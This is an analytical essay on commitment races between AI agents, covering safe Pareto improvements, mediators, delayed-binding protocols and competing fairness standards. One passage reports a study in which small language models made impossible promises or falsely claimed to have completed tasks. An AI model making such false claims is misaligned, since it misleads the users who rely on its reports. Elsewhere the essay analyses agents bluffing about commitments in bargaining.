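The main result is that each agent can guarantee itself the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. They illustrate it with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Meeting in slot 1 gives their users payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3), and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. The efficient outcomes range from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the guarantee is 1 each, which they can get by meeting in slot 3.

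Without renegotiation, both users could get 0 even though the assistants can read each other's code. This can happen if each assistant thinks the other is probably running a program that gives way to anyone who always insists on their favourite slot, because each then submits a program that always insists.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agents commit without knowing what the other has committed to, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
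- They can read each other's programs perfectly and know each other's payoffs.
- If adding an outcome to its set costs an agent nothing, it adds it.
- Each agent believes that the other won't respond to these additions by offering it less.

The last assumption seems reasonable if Bob would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, so Bob has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only to rivals that don't renegotiate more aggressively seems like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

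The guarantee can't be raised in general, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and must improve the outcome in each. As DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show in a longer version of the paper, each agent may expect the other to concede almost everything in the final round, and so make only tiny concessions in earlier rounds. If both do this, they end up barely above the guaranteed minimum.

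DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to also fight over the selection rule, because an agent can respond to an unfavourable rule by narrowing its set. If both sets contain a single outcome, for instance, every rule picks that one. The agents must still settle on a rule, but agreeing on one matters more to them than which one they choose.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often the selection problem arises. They generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. With token games and side payments, 46 percent of the games had a safe Pareto improvement, compared with 9 percent without payments. In about 18 percent of the games with an improvement, the players had to bargain over which one to use. In most of the others, only one player could gain. These figures may have little bearing on disputes over mediators, since random payoffs don't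 usually produce two parties who each want most of the same thing.

### What the guarantee is worth

In the acceptance game, an agent's worst efficient outcome is the one its rival's favourite mediator would choose. The guarantee is therefore weaker the more strongly each mediator favours one agent.

| Share from favourite mediator | Guaranteed payoff | Gain over a conflict payoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|
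| 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |

The guarantee helps less when some mediators are lopsided, and lopsided mediators also make holding out more tempting. If some mediators would award everything to one side, the worst efficient outcome gives an agent nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help agents that would get 10 each from conflict.

A guaranteed minimum payoff is worth much more when conflict is catastrophic. If the alternative is a war that leaves each side with −100, a guarantee of even 0 leaves each side 100 units better off. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, renegotiation lets them avoid annihilation without settling who should yield.

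### Whether cheaper conflict raises demands

Agents with a fallback may make higher demands, just as people with insurance may take more risks. Suppose both agents in the acceptance game know that they will get 30 each, instead of 10, if they both hold out. If each still holds out half the time, as in the original equilibrium, their average payoff rises from 40 to 45.

But holding out no longer carries any risk. Against a holdout, an agent gets 30 whether it holds out or accepts any mediator. Holding out gets it 70 rather than 50 against an agent that accepts any mediator. If both agents always hold out as a result, they get 30 each, less than the 40 they averaged with no fallback. If each holds out with probability *p*, the average is 50 − 20*p*², which falls below 40 once *p* exceeds about 71 percent. The fallback still guarantees each agent at least 30, but it can leave them worse off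 than having no fallback.

Less damaging conflict also helps agents that resist holdouts. An agent that insists on at least 50 now gets 30 against a holdout instead of 10. That is the same as it would get by giving way, so it has less reason to stop insisting. But a holdout that meets such an agent now gets 20 less than the even split, instead of 40 less. The overall effect depends on how many agents resist.

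A token game like the one in the Chicken example avoids the problem by rescaling every payoff. That isn't possible in the acceptance game without outside help, because the mediators already divide all 100 units, leaving nothing to improve those outcomes with.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a financial contract to an outsider. In the acceptance game, Alice and Bob would promise an investor that if both held out, they would use the even-handed mediator, keep only the 10 units each that conflict would have given them, and pay the investor the other 80. An investor who expected both to hold out a quarter of the time would pay up to 20 units for this promise, or 10 to each agent. They keep this money whatever happens, so their incentives don't change. Each still holds out half the time, but their average payoff rises from 40 to 50, the same as if they had always split the units evenly.

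The scheme works only if the agents make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise, they could raise the price by committing to hold out more often. So it won't work for agents that have already raced to bind themselves. Both agents would also have to trust whoever enforced the contract.

### Keeping demands independent of the fallback

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that an agent's demands might have to meet before others would agree to a safe Pareto improvement with it.

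Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demands it would make if the other side weren't taking part. If Alice's demands meet this condition, Bob can't weaken his bargaining position by taking part.

Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Alice might demand 60 percent whether or not Bob takes part, but only because she expects him to. If she would have demanded 50 percent had she known he wouldn't, she satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. The same is true of the agents that always hold out in the example above. Neither sees the other's program before choosing its demand, but both demand more because they expect a fallback.

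DiGiovanni is less sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary. One argument for requiring it is that some rivals won't use safe Pareto improvements. If Alice demands more because she expects a fallback and then meets such a rival, she is more likely to end up in the original, harmful conflict than if she had never heard of safe Pareto improvements.

The order of events may therefore matter. If Alice's agent adopts a surrogate goal before it decides how to bargain, it will want to avoid having that goal frustrated, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. If it decides on its demands first, it doesn't yet care about the surrogate threats they might provoke. A surrogate goal might also be easier to verify. Bob could check that Alice had changed her agent's goal and let the agent make the decision, without working out what it would have demanded in other circumstances.

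### When one side moves first

The guarantee assumes that neither side knows the other's commitment when it chooses its own, which may not be true in a race. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but says it needs more careful checking.

An agent that expects to move first may prefer conflict to remain damaging, as the acceptance game shows. Suppose Alice commits to holding out for 70, and Bob sees this before he chooses. If she has also offered the fallback of 30 each, he gets 30 whether or not he accepts her mediator, so she can't count on getting 70. Without the fallback, he would get 10 by refusing, so he would accept. Alice could instead offer Bob a fallback of 29, which would give him a reason to accept and still prevent most of the damage if he refused, but she would be relying on a difference of one unit to persuade him.

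DiGiovanni and colleagues add that the first agent's decision whether to renegotiate could reveal private information. Advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself. Or they might rely on cruder information, such as whether a rival uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against rivals that do. The existing results don't cover these cases.

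Some time pressure could therefore remain. If safe Pareto improvements are harder to arrange once one side has moved, an agent may need to commit to one early. Surrogate goals, too, arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Hurrying to adopt a fallback is less dangerous than hurrying to make a demand, but an agent could still choose badly. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks a hasty commitment by an AI or its developers could rule them out.

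### Commitments that bind after a delay

The Boomerang protocol would give agents time to discover a clash before it became permanent. They would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body, and no commitment would bind until a fixed period had passed. Before then, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that registered later could make its decision depend on the other agent's.

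Suppose Alice registers a commitment to accept only her favourite mediator. A second later, before Bob learns of this, he registers a commitment to accept only his. In an ordinary race, they would be stuck with 10 each. With a delay of one minute, Bob has time to submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". Alice keeps hers, so she gets 70 and he gets 30.

The seals are meant to prevent a second race, in which each agent would try to be the first to prove that it wouldn't withdraw. Anyone who learned an agent's decision early could cancel that agent's commitment, so Alice would have good reason not to reveal her decision to Bob.

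Another rule lets the earlier agent's decision depend on the later agent's if both consent, so they can replace a hasty result with a better one. In a version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves gets −20. The driver who registered second could propose that both stop and that he publicly admit defeat and pay the other driver 1. That would give the first driver 11 and the second −1. The acceptance game has no such gain after Bob withdraws, because Alice's mediator already divides all the units.

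The protocol still rewards the agent that registers first, so it leaves one race at the beginning. Bob could also keep his commitment, hoping that Alice would back down. Agents could evade the rules by making commitments elsewhere, or by announcing a decision publicly and paying a trusted outsider to seal it for them.

More fundamentally, the shared system is itself a third party that both agents must accept. If Bob expects to be slower than Alice, he expects to get 30 under its rules, and may refuse to use it for the same reason he would refuse her favourite mediator. The system would probably be easier to introduce before the agents knew which of them would be faster.

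### Penalties that grow with the overlap

Another design makes the damage depend on how far apart the two demands are. In an example from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. Each agent destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51. Each penalty reduces the other agent's share, which triggers a further penalty, until both have 47 percent.

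The extra half-point is meant to deter greedy demands. If agents destroyed only what the other side held above 49 percent, an agent could safely demand 70. It would get 70 against a rival that asked for 30, and otherwise it would keep 49, as much as a more modest demand would have got it.

Under the same rule, if two agents make equal demands that add up to more than 100 percent, each gets 50 minus one and a half times the overlap. Demands of 55 leave each with 35 percent, demands of 60 leave each with 20, and demands of about 67 or more leave both with nothing. Two agents that insisted on 70 would do worse under this rule than in the original acceptance game, where they got 10 each. Reducing the extra penalty from half a point to a tenth would leave them with about 26 percent each, but would also discourage high demands less. Graded penalties are thus better suited to agents whose ideas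 of a fair split differ by a few points than to agents that each want most of the pie.

The post originally presented these penalties as part of a solution to commitment races in general. Its author lost confidence in that after finding that early, blunt commitments might still win. The author still thinks that if both sides race and their demands clash only slightly, the penalties might keep the clash from escalating into disaster.

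## When refusing a mediator early pays

An agent gains by committing to refuse a mediator only if the other side learns of the commitment and gives way. In the acceptance game, Bob lets Alice have 70 of the 100 units only because he knows that she has committed and that conflict would leave him with 10. Her commitment can't change what he does if he never learns of it, so he may be able to protect himself by not checking whether she has made one.

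### The blindfold argument

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post made this argument using the game of Chicken. A driver who expects the other to throw out the steering wheel can put on a blindfold. Throwing out the wheel then achieves nothing, because the blindfolded driver won't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter then gave each driver a laser scanner that beeps to show whether the other car has swerved. The drivers can now react to each other's swerving but not to each other's commitments, so they are back in ordinary Chicken.

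Kokotajlo replied that a driver with only a blindfold beats a driver who also has a scanner, because the driver with the scanner learns that the other hasn't swerved, and so swerves. If both drivers expect the other to bring a scanner, both may leave theirs at home and crash. The commenter answered that leaving the scanner behind helps only if the other driver knows about it. But a blindfold doesn't stop the other driver from seeing the wearer. Kokotajlo therefore sees putting one on as much like committing to act on prior beliefs, in the hope that the other driver will notice and adapt.

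The acceptance game supports Kokotajlo. Suppose Alice knows that Bob isn't looking. If she expects him to accept any mediator, she holds out and gets 70, so not looking hasn't helped him. If she expects him to insist on at least 50, holding out would get her only 10, so she settles for the even-handed mediator. Bob is protected by the policy he follows while he isn't looking, and not looking only stops Alice from changing that policy.

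If neither agent looks, neither has a reason to hurry, but they can still collide because each must choose without knowing what the other will do.

Even so, an agent can have good reasons to limit what it learns. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises research on agents that can simulate one another at a payoff penalty. Simulation can lead agents to cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

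DiGiovanni treats not looking as temporary. An agent can close an information channel, such as a server both sides trust, and reopen it once it can prove its own commitment. While Alice's channel is closed, Bob has less to gain by binding himself to his favourite mediator, because he would be gambling that her finished acceptance rule would allow that mediator.

The danger is that Bob may do the same. Suppose Alice ends up accepting only mediators that use the Nash solution, while Bob accepts only those that use Kalai-Smorodinsky. Each solution would give its supporter 55 units and the other agent 45. When they open their channels, they discover that their rules conflict, and they get 10 each. If either agent had looked before finishing its rule, it could have settled for 45.

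Closing a channel also works only if the other side believes it is closed. If Alice suspects that Bob is secretly looking, she still has a reason to commit early. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether one agent can force another to verify the first agent's commitments. If Alice could force Bob to verify hers, refusing to look would be useless to him.

### What happens to an agent that stays out

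An agent's gain from refusing also depends on how the mediator treats those who stay out. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* compares two approaches. A punishing mediator picks the best joint outcome if everyone delegates. Otherwise, it uses the agents who delegated to do as much harm as possible to those who didn't. For example, if one customer of a restaurant-booking platform insisted on choosing their own restaurant, the platform would send everyone else there too. The crowding would punish that customer but also spoil dinner for everyone who had cooperated.

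The Pareto mediator avoids this. It works out what each player would get from the submitted moves, then looks for moves that give the players who delegated the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. It changes nothing unless at least two players delegate.

With two players, delegating to the Pareto mediator is never worse than making the same move alone. If the other player stays out, nothing changes, and if the other player delegates, the result stays the same or improves. This guarantee doesn't hold for larger groups, where staying out is sometimes better. In simulations with randomly generated games, simple learning agents did about equally well with the Pareto mediator and the punishing mediator when there were two players with two moves each. The punishing mediator did progressively worse as the number of players or moves grew, and few agents delegated to it when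 there were many moves.

The Pareto mediator does surprisingly well in a dispute over 100 units. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to it, and each can submit a demand for 70 or stay flexible. If both demand 70, they would get 10 each without the mediator, so it can choose a better outcome. Several splits have the same total, and in the table the mediator is assumed to choose the even one. Alice's payoff is listed first.

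| Both delegate | Bob stays flexible | Bob demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Alice demands 70** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Each agent now does better by demanding 70, whatever the other does. Both therefore demand 70, and the mediator gives them 50 each, so the clashing demands that made the original game dangerous no longer harm either agent.

Alice can still do better by refusing early. Suppose she binds herself to stay out and demand 70, and Bob sees this before he moves. The mediator has at most one client, so it can't change anything. Bob gets 10 if he also demands 70, but 30 if he stays flexible, so he stays flexible and Alice gets 70. The guarantee that delegating is never worse still holds, because it takes Bob's submitted move as given, whereas Alice's early refusal changes his move.

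### Why the order of moves still matters

A mediator could instead be firm with agents that don't delegate to it. For example, it could split the units evenly if both agents delegate. If only one does, it would bargain for that agent and never let the other have more than half. How well this works depends on who moves first.

| First move, seen by the other agent | Second agent's options | Outcome for Alice and Bob |
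|---|---|---|
| Bob delegates | Alice gets 50 by joining, or 10 by refusing and demanding 70 | 50, 50 |
| Alice refuses and demands 70 | Bob gets 10 by delegating, or 30 by yielding | 70, 30 |

Alice can gain by refusing the mediator only if she commits before Bob delegates. Once she is bound, delegating would bring Bob into conflict with her, so he avoids the mediator and yields. A delay before commitments became binding would give Bob time to respond, but he would still prefer 30 units to 10.

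Delegating to a firm mediator is therefore a move in the commitment race. It protects Bob just as visibly insisting on 50 would, and gives him the same reason to hurry.

If Alice can't see whether Bob has delegated, her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is. Let *d* be the probability that he has, and suppose he yields if he hasn't delegated. Refusing and demanding 70 gives her 70(1 − *d*) + 10*d* on average, compared with 50 for joining, so refusing is better only if *d* is below one third. A mediator that many agents already use could therefore discourage early refusals, while a new one would do little to discourage them.

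Harsher punishment for refusing would lower the number of users a mediator needs. If Alice got 0 instead of 10 by refusing a mediator that Bob had already joined, she would refuse only if she thought the chance that he had joined was below about 29 percent. If she got −100, that threshold would fall to about 12 percent. But the punishment would probably hurt Bob too, which would give him less reason to join when he isn't sure whether Alice has already refused.

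### When there are more than two parties

If one of ten agents holds out, a mediator could arrange a deal among the other nine. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, examine how much difference this makes. As in the group bargaining model described earlier, players commit to minimum shares, and each commitment holds with a fixed probability. Commitments last for one round, in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the players start another round, but the delay makes a deal worth less to them.

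If a deal needs everyone's vote, there is always an equilibrium in which the players demand so much that they can agree only when at most one commitment holds. With three players, they reach a deal in half of all rounds if commitments hold half the time, but in fewer than 3 percent of rounds if commitments hold 90 percent of the time. In the 90 percent case, if each round of delay also reduces the value of a deal by a tenth, the three players can expect to share only about 22 percent of what an immediate deal would be worth.

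An efficient equilibrium, in which the players make compatible demands and agree at once, exists only if commitments are reliable enough. Otherwise, a player does better by raising its demand in the hope that someone else's commitment will fail and leave more to take. At least one commitment is more likely to fail in a larger group, so each commitment has to be more reliable.

| Number of players | How often commitments must hold for an efficient equilibrium to exist |
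|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 92% |

AI agents might make very reliable commitments and negotiate very quickly, which would help but wouldn't guarantee a good result. As the time between rounds approaches zero, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but so does the most aggressive one, in which the players expect to get almost nothing. The agents would still have to coordinate on the efficient one.

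In the model, the problem disappears if a deal can go ahead with even one player left out, because the proposer leaves out the player that demands the most. Players then compete to be included by demanding less, and none demands more than it could expect to get by waiting.

This suggests that a mediator for ten agents should begin work once nine have accepted it. An agent that had bound itself to refuse would then risk exclusion instead of holding up everyone else. But when three players decide by majority, the excluded player gets nothing and the proposer keeps more than two thirds. Miettinen and Vanberg warn that decisions made without unanimity may also harm members who didn't consent, which their model doesn't include.

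The model also assumes that the excluded player can't undo the result. That may be true of a company left out of a technical standard, but a heavily armed state left out of a territorial settlement may be able to overturn it. If the tenth agent can start a ruinous war, the other nine need its consent in practice, regardless of the mediator's rules.

### What a refusal reveals

In the examples above, both agents know what conflict would give each of them. If they don't, a refusal also conveys information. *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (Celik and Peters, 2011) shows that some outcomes are possible only if a party sometimes refuses the agreement on offer.

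In the paper's example, two firms might form a cartel. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 0.7, which both firms know. Firm 2's unit cost is either 0.65 or 1, with equal probability, and only Firm 2 knows which. The price of their product is 1 minus their total output. If either firm refuses the cartel agreement, they compete by choosing their outputs simultaneously.

Under the agreement, Firm 1 produces nothing, while Firm 2 produces 0.175 and pays Firm 1 about 0.0069. If Firm 2 has low costs, it accepts, because it earns about 0.024 by accepting and would earn only 0.01 by refusing. If it has high costs, it refuses, because it would lose money on every unit. Firm 2's answer therefore reveals its costs, and Firm 1 takes them into account when choosing its output if they compete.

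Firm 1 expects a profit of about 0.01472, slightly less than the 0.01475 it would expect from competing without knowing Firm 2's costs. Its profit is lower because a low-cost Firm 2 competes more aggressively when its rival knows that its costs are low. Refusing the agreement wouldn't help Firm 1, since Firm 2's answer would reveal its costs anyway. If Firm 2 always accepted, its answer would reveal nothing, and Firm 1 could get at least 0.01475 by refusing. Offering an agreement can therefore change what a party gets by refusing it, though the difference here is tiny.

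The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research information service, compares this to a couple discussing marriage. If they fail to agree, both are as free as before, but what they have learned about each other may change the relationship.

Something similar could happen with AI mediators. Suppose Alice would get either 10 or 55 units from conflict, and only she knows which. If she would get 55, she has good reason to turn down an even split. Bob, who would get only 10 from conflict, is then better off offering her 56 than fighting. But if refusing makes Alice look strong, she has a reason to bluff by refusing even when she would get only 10. She might commit to refusing early, before Bob can learn which amount she would get.

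Celik and Peters also assume that after a refusal, each firm does whatever is then best for it. They contrast this with a model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the agreement can instruct a firm that accepted to flood the market if the other refuses. The refusing firm then earns nothing, so it has much less reason to refuse. Human firms might not carry out a punishment that also costs them money. An AI agent that had irrevocably delegated to a punishing mediator would have to, so Myerson's assumption may suit such agents better. But an agent that could bind itself to a punishment could probably also bind itself to a refusal.

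### Mediators that keep acceptances private

If accepting a mediator looks weak, the mediator could keep each side's acceptance secret until both have accepted. John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary and experienced mediator, described this technique for agreeing on a compromise. Each side tells the mediator privately whether it would accept the compromise, and the mediator announces a deal only if both say yes.

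Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, finds that this doesn't work in its simplest form. In the model, two agents have to divide a dollar. Some agents are inflexible and always demand the same large share, while flexible agents pretend to be inflexible, hoping the other side will give in first. An agent that reveals it is flexible while the other might still be inflexible has to concede at once.

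Suppose a flexible agent privately accepts the compromise and the mediator announces nothing. The agent now has more reason to think that its rival is inflexible, and so more reason to give in. A flexible rival can exploit this by rejecting the compromise and waiting for the agent to concede. The mediator therefore can't improve on direct bargaining.

In Fanning's solution, the mediator sometimes says nothing even when both sides have accepted. Silence is then weaker evidence that the rival is inflexible, so accepting is less risky. Suppose inflexible agents demand 75 cents, and each agent has a 25 percent chance of being inflexible. If the mediator announces 79 percent of the deals that both sides accept, flexible agents average 40 cents, compared with 25 cents without a mediator. They would average 44 cents if they could recognise each other immediately. If half of all agents are inflexible,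 the mediator can announce only 38 percent of deals, and the average falls to 30 cents.

Fanning's later paper, *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (2023), works out the best timing for a mediator. The mediator asks for private information immediately, arranges deals between flexible agents early, and delays deals that involve an inflexible agent.

Mediation is less promising when many agents are inflexible. For agents that care only about their average payoff, Fanning (2019) finds that mediation helps only if the share that inflexible agents demand exceeds the probability of meeting one. A third party that could impose agreements would do much better, and could avoid all waste in exactly the cases where mediation fails. Fanning concludes that the agents' freedom to ignore the mediator is a much bigger obstacle than their private information.

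The inflexible agents in this model resemble agents that have bound themselves to refuse unfavourable mediators. But Fanning takes their number as given, so the results don't show whether mediation would encourage more agents to bind themselves, which is the main worry about a meta-level race.

### How well agents would need to verify refusals

Whether an AI agent benefits from refusing a mediator early depends heavily on whether agents can prove their refusals to each other. Suppose Alice says she has bound herself to a mediator that would award her *s* units, and Bob assigns probability *r* to her claim. If he insists on an even split, he gets 10 if she is telling the truth and 50 if she is bluffing, or 50 − 40*r* on average. If he accepts her mediator, he gets 100 − *s*. He should therefore accept her mediator if *r* is greater than (*s* − 50)/40.

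| Share Alice insists on | How sure Bob must be before giving way |
|---|---|
| 60 | 25% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 80 | 75% |
| 90 | 100% |

Early refusal can therefore benefit Alice even if Bob's verification is imperfect. Suppose half of all claimed refusals are genuine, and Bob has a test that passes every genuine one and a fifth of the bluffs. A refusal that passes is genuine 83 percent of the time, so Alice could hold out for as much as 83 units. But successful bluffing would attract more bluffers. If only a tenth of claimed refusals were genuine, Alice could hold out for no more than about 64 units under the same test.

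A promise alone is poor evidence of what an agent will do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models treat announcements as binding while others treat them as cheap talk. Language models also promise things they can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked models for services such as reminders, without giving them tools or telling them when they would run again. Four small open models responded with an impossible promise or a false claim to have done the task 45.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent for a frontier model. An observer could detect these failures from the agent's set-up and a single reply, so Bob should check whether anything in Alice's set-up could enforce her refusal.

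Researchers have begun to build better forms of proof. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes a way to confirm that an agent is running the model, prompt and settings it declared. The method could show that Alice's agent has instructions to refuse lopsided mediators, but not that the agent would obey them under pressure.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) go further in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* by controlling what an agent can do. The agent runs inside a system called the Airlock. To act on anything the contract protects, it must submit a proof that the action respects the contract, which the Airlock checks before carrying out the action. Both parties can inspect the Airlock's software beforehand, and the guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious. So far, Ciliberto and colleagues have developed the system for one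 agent under one contract.

In principle, Alice could use such a contract to forbid her agent from accepting certain mediators. But the contract would bind only that agent, and her side could send another agent to accept them. Her refusal would be credible only if the Airlock also controlled whatever she was bargaining with, such as her money or computing power. Bob could use the same system to bind himself to even-handed mediators, so better verification wouldn't necessarily favour holdouts.

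Proving that an agent hasn't looked at a rival's commitment may be harder than proving that a commitment was made. *PCM* (2026) describes a protocol in which messages between AI agents carry cryptographic evidence that a party other than the sender recorded an event. Alice could use such evidence to show that she had registered a commitment. Bob would have to show that he hadn't read it, but even if a log has no record of his reading it, he could have learned of it elsewhere.

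The most useful evidence would show whether agents can verify each other's refusals without first accepting a shared third party. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers several ways agents might verify commitments. They might inspect each other directly, but advanced systems may be as hard to interpret as human brains. Even an agent that made itself transparent could have secretly set something up in its environment beforehand. Agents might also build a much more powerful system to check everyone's commitments, or rely on chains of agents that already trust each other.

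If direct inspection works, Alice can prove an early refusal to Bob before any mediator exists, and the objection to mediators applies fully. If the agents instead need a common verifier, they have to agree on one before either can credibly refuse a mediator. That verifier could decline to certify commitments to reject even-handed mediators, although the agents might then disagree about which verifier to use.

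To distinguish these cases experimentally, researchers could let independently developed agents bind themselves to acceptance rules, and mix in bluffs and revocable commitments. They could then measure how often rivals identify the binding commitments, with and without a shared verifier. They would also need to test whether an agent could get around its commitment by acting through a copy or a successor.

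Whether refusing a mediator early is worthwhile may change over time. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that early advanced systems may be bad at making credible commitments, and that later ones may redesign themselves to be easier to verify. If so, agents may at first be unable to prove that they will refuse a mediator, and developers would have the best chance of getting an even-handed one into wide use before that changed.

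## Whether agents would agree on which mediator is fair

Many disputes have no obvious even split. In these, two agents that both want to be fair may still favour different mediators.

### Two fair mediators with different splits

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 hours of computing time. Alice could use all of it, but Bob could use at most 50 hours. If they can't agree, neither gets any. If Alice gets *a* hours and Bob gets *b*, then *a* + *b* is at most 100 and *b* is at most 50.

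A mediator that uses the Nash solution would give Alice and Bob 50 hours each, which maximises *a* × *b*. One that uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each two thirds of the most they could get, which is 66.7 hours for Alice and 33.3 for Bob.

Both agents can defend their preferred mediator. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that the two solutions share three axioms but differ on a fourth. Both solutions waste nothing, treat the parties alike when their positions are symmetrical, and don't depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff.

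Under Nash's fourth axiom, contraction independence, parties who would choose a certain split should stick with it if some of the other options disappear. Bob can use this to argue for 50 hours each. If he could use all 100 hours, the problem would be symmetrical and the answer would be 50 each. His limit of 50 only removes options they wouldn't have chosen anyway.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with individual monotonicity, the requirement that new options never leave a party worse off if they don't change the most that the other party could get. Alice can make a similar argument. If a bad scheduler wastes an hour for every hour Bob uses, each of his hours takes two from her, and both solutions give her 50 hours and him 25. A better scheduler removes the waste without changing the most that each could get, which is 100 hours for her and 50 for him. The Nash solution then gives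 the whole improvement to Bob, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives both of them a third more than before.

Agents could also choose other principles. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) describes a real negotiation between a small company and a partner 2,000 times its size over how to share a saving of $5 million. The partner wanted $4 million, arguing that money mattered so little to it that it needed more to benefit equally. The small company replied that if money mattered so little, the partner could easily give up the $4 million.

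Nalebuff shows that applying Nash's axioms to what each side sacrifices, compared with its ideal outcome, can give a different answer from applying them to what it gains. In the computing example, the sacrifice version gives Alice 75 hours and Bob 25, so each gives up 25. An agent that believes in equality could therefore defend equal hours, equal fractions or equal sacrifices.

Nalebuff looks for solutions that give the same answer from both perspectives. Under somewhat weaker axioms, these must lie between Kalai-Smorodinsky and the split that maximises the sum of the parties' payoffs, with each payoff measured as a fraction of that party's maximum. In the example, that range runs from 66.7 hours for Alice down to 50. This rules out 75 but does nothing to settle the original dispute.

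### What the disagreement costs

Suppose Alice insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky mediator, which would give her 66.7 hours and Bob 33.3. Bob regards 50 each as fair and follows Yudkowsky's rule of accepting unfair terms just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by insisting on them. He therefore accepts just under three quarters of the time (50/66.7). On average, Alice gets just under 50 hours, Bob gets about 25, and about 25 are wasted.

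The same thing happens if Bob insists on the Nash mediator and Alice applies the rule using her own idea of fairness. She thinks he should get 33.3 hours, so she accepts with a probability just under two thirds, and each averages 33.3 hours. The rule works as intended in both cases, because neither gains by insisting. But neither was trying to take advantage of the other, so the hours they lose don't deter any exploitation.

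The two AIs in *The Commitment Races problem* go to war over the same difference, because each has committed to punishing it heavily. Bob's refusals deprive Alice only of what she would have gained by insisting. If he had instead committed to punishing bullies no matter the consequences, both of them could have lost much more than the 100 hours they were dividing, in a dispute over 16.7 hours. Most of the damage in Kokotajlo's example therefore comes from the punishment, and agents could avoid that damage without first agreeing on what is fair.

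How much the agents lose by disagreeing also depends on how far apart their two standards are. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate over the country's tariff on EU goods. The EU wants a low tariff, and the country, which is more risk-averse, wants a high one. The Nash solution gives a tariff of 33 percent, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 38 percent. If the EU insisted on Nash and the country followed Yudkowsky's rule with Kalai-Smorodinsky as its standard, the country would refuse only about 7 percent of the time.

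A commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought agents could avoid the war by treating their definition of bullying as provisional. An agent would use its best current definition to decide what to resist, but make an exception if it found that it had overlooked a standard that a reasonable agent might hold. If it discovered its mistake only after punishing someone, it could compensate them and make a sacrifice to prove that its remorse was genuine.

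The commenter saw difficulties with this. The exception can't cover every new belief, or nobody would take the agent's threats seriously. A rival could also set a deadline too short for the agent to reconsider, as salespeople do with offers that expire on the spot. Kokotajlo thought the proposals were pretty good, but expected them to have flaws that nobody had found yet. Developers would also have to make sure their AIs followed the proposals.

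### Punishing the other side's idea of fairness

Yudkowsky's rule lets each agent decide for itself what is fair. Soto pointed out that a rival could check whether an agent was following the rule and which idea of fairness it was using, then punish it more the further that idea was from the rival's own. An agent that adapted to avoid the punishment would take on the rival's idea of fairness.

For example, Alice could refuse all deals with agents that apply the rule using 50 hours each as the fair split. Bob would then get nothing if he kept that standard and 33.3 hours if he adopted hers. But he could do the same to her, leaving her to choose between nothing and 50 hours. If both did this and neither gave way, both would get nothing.

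Soto thinks Yudkowsky's rule is appealing only if one assumes that the other player will adapt to it. An agent that expects this should try to shape the other's incentives, but one that expects the other to be a step ahead should adapt instead. Soto sees this choice as the fundamental trade-off in bargaining, and isn't convinced that all superintelligent agents would resolve it in similar enough ways, because their answers would depend on their early beliefs.

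Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and whoever picks the higher one gets $9 out of $10. He expects sufficiently smart agents to behave so that nobody gains by being more sophisticated than them, and to see no benefit in outdoing an opponent that has reached the same minimum level. If an opponent foolishly played for the higher level anyway, Yudkowsky said he would refuse any offer below $9, whatever level the opponent picked.

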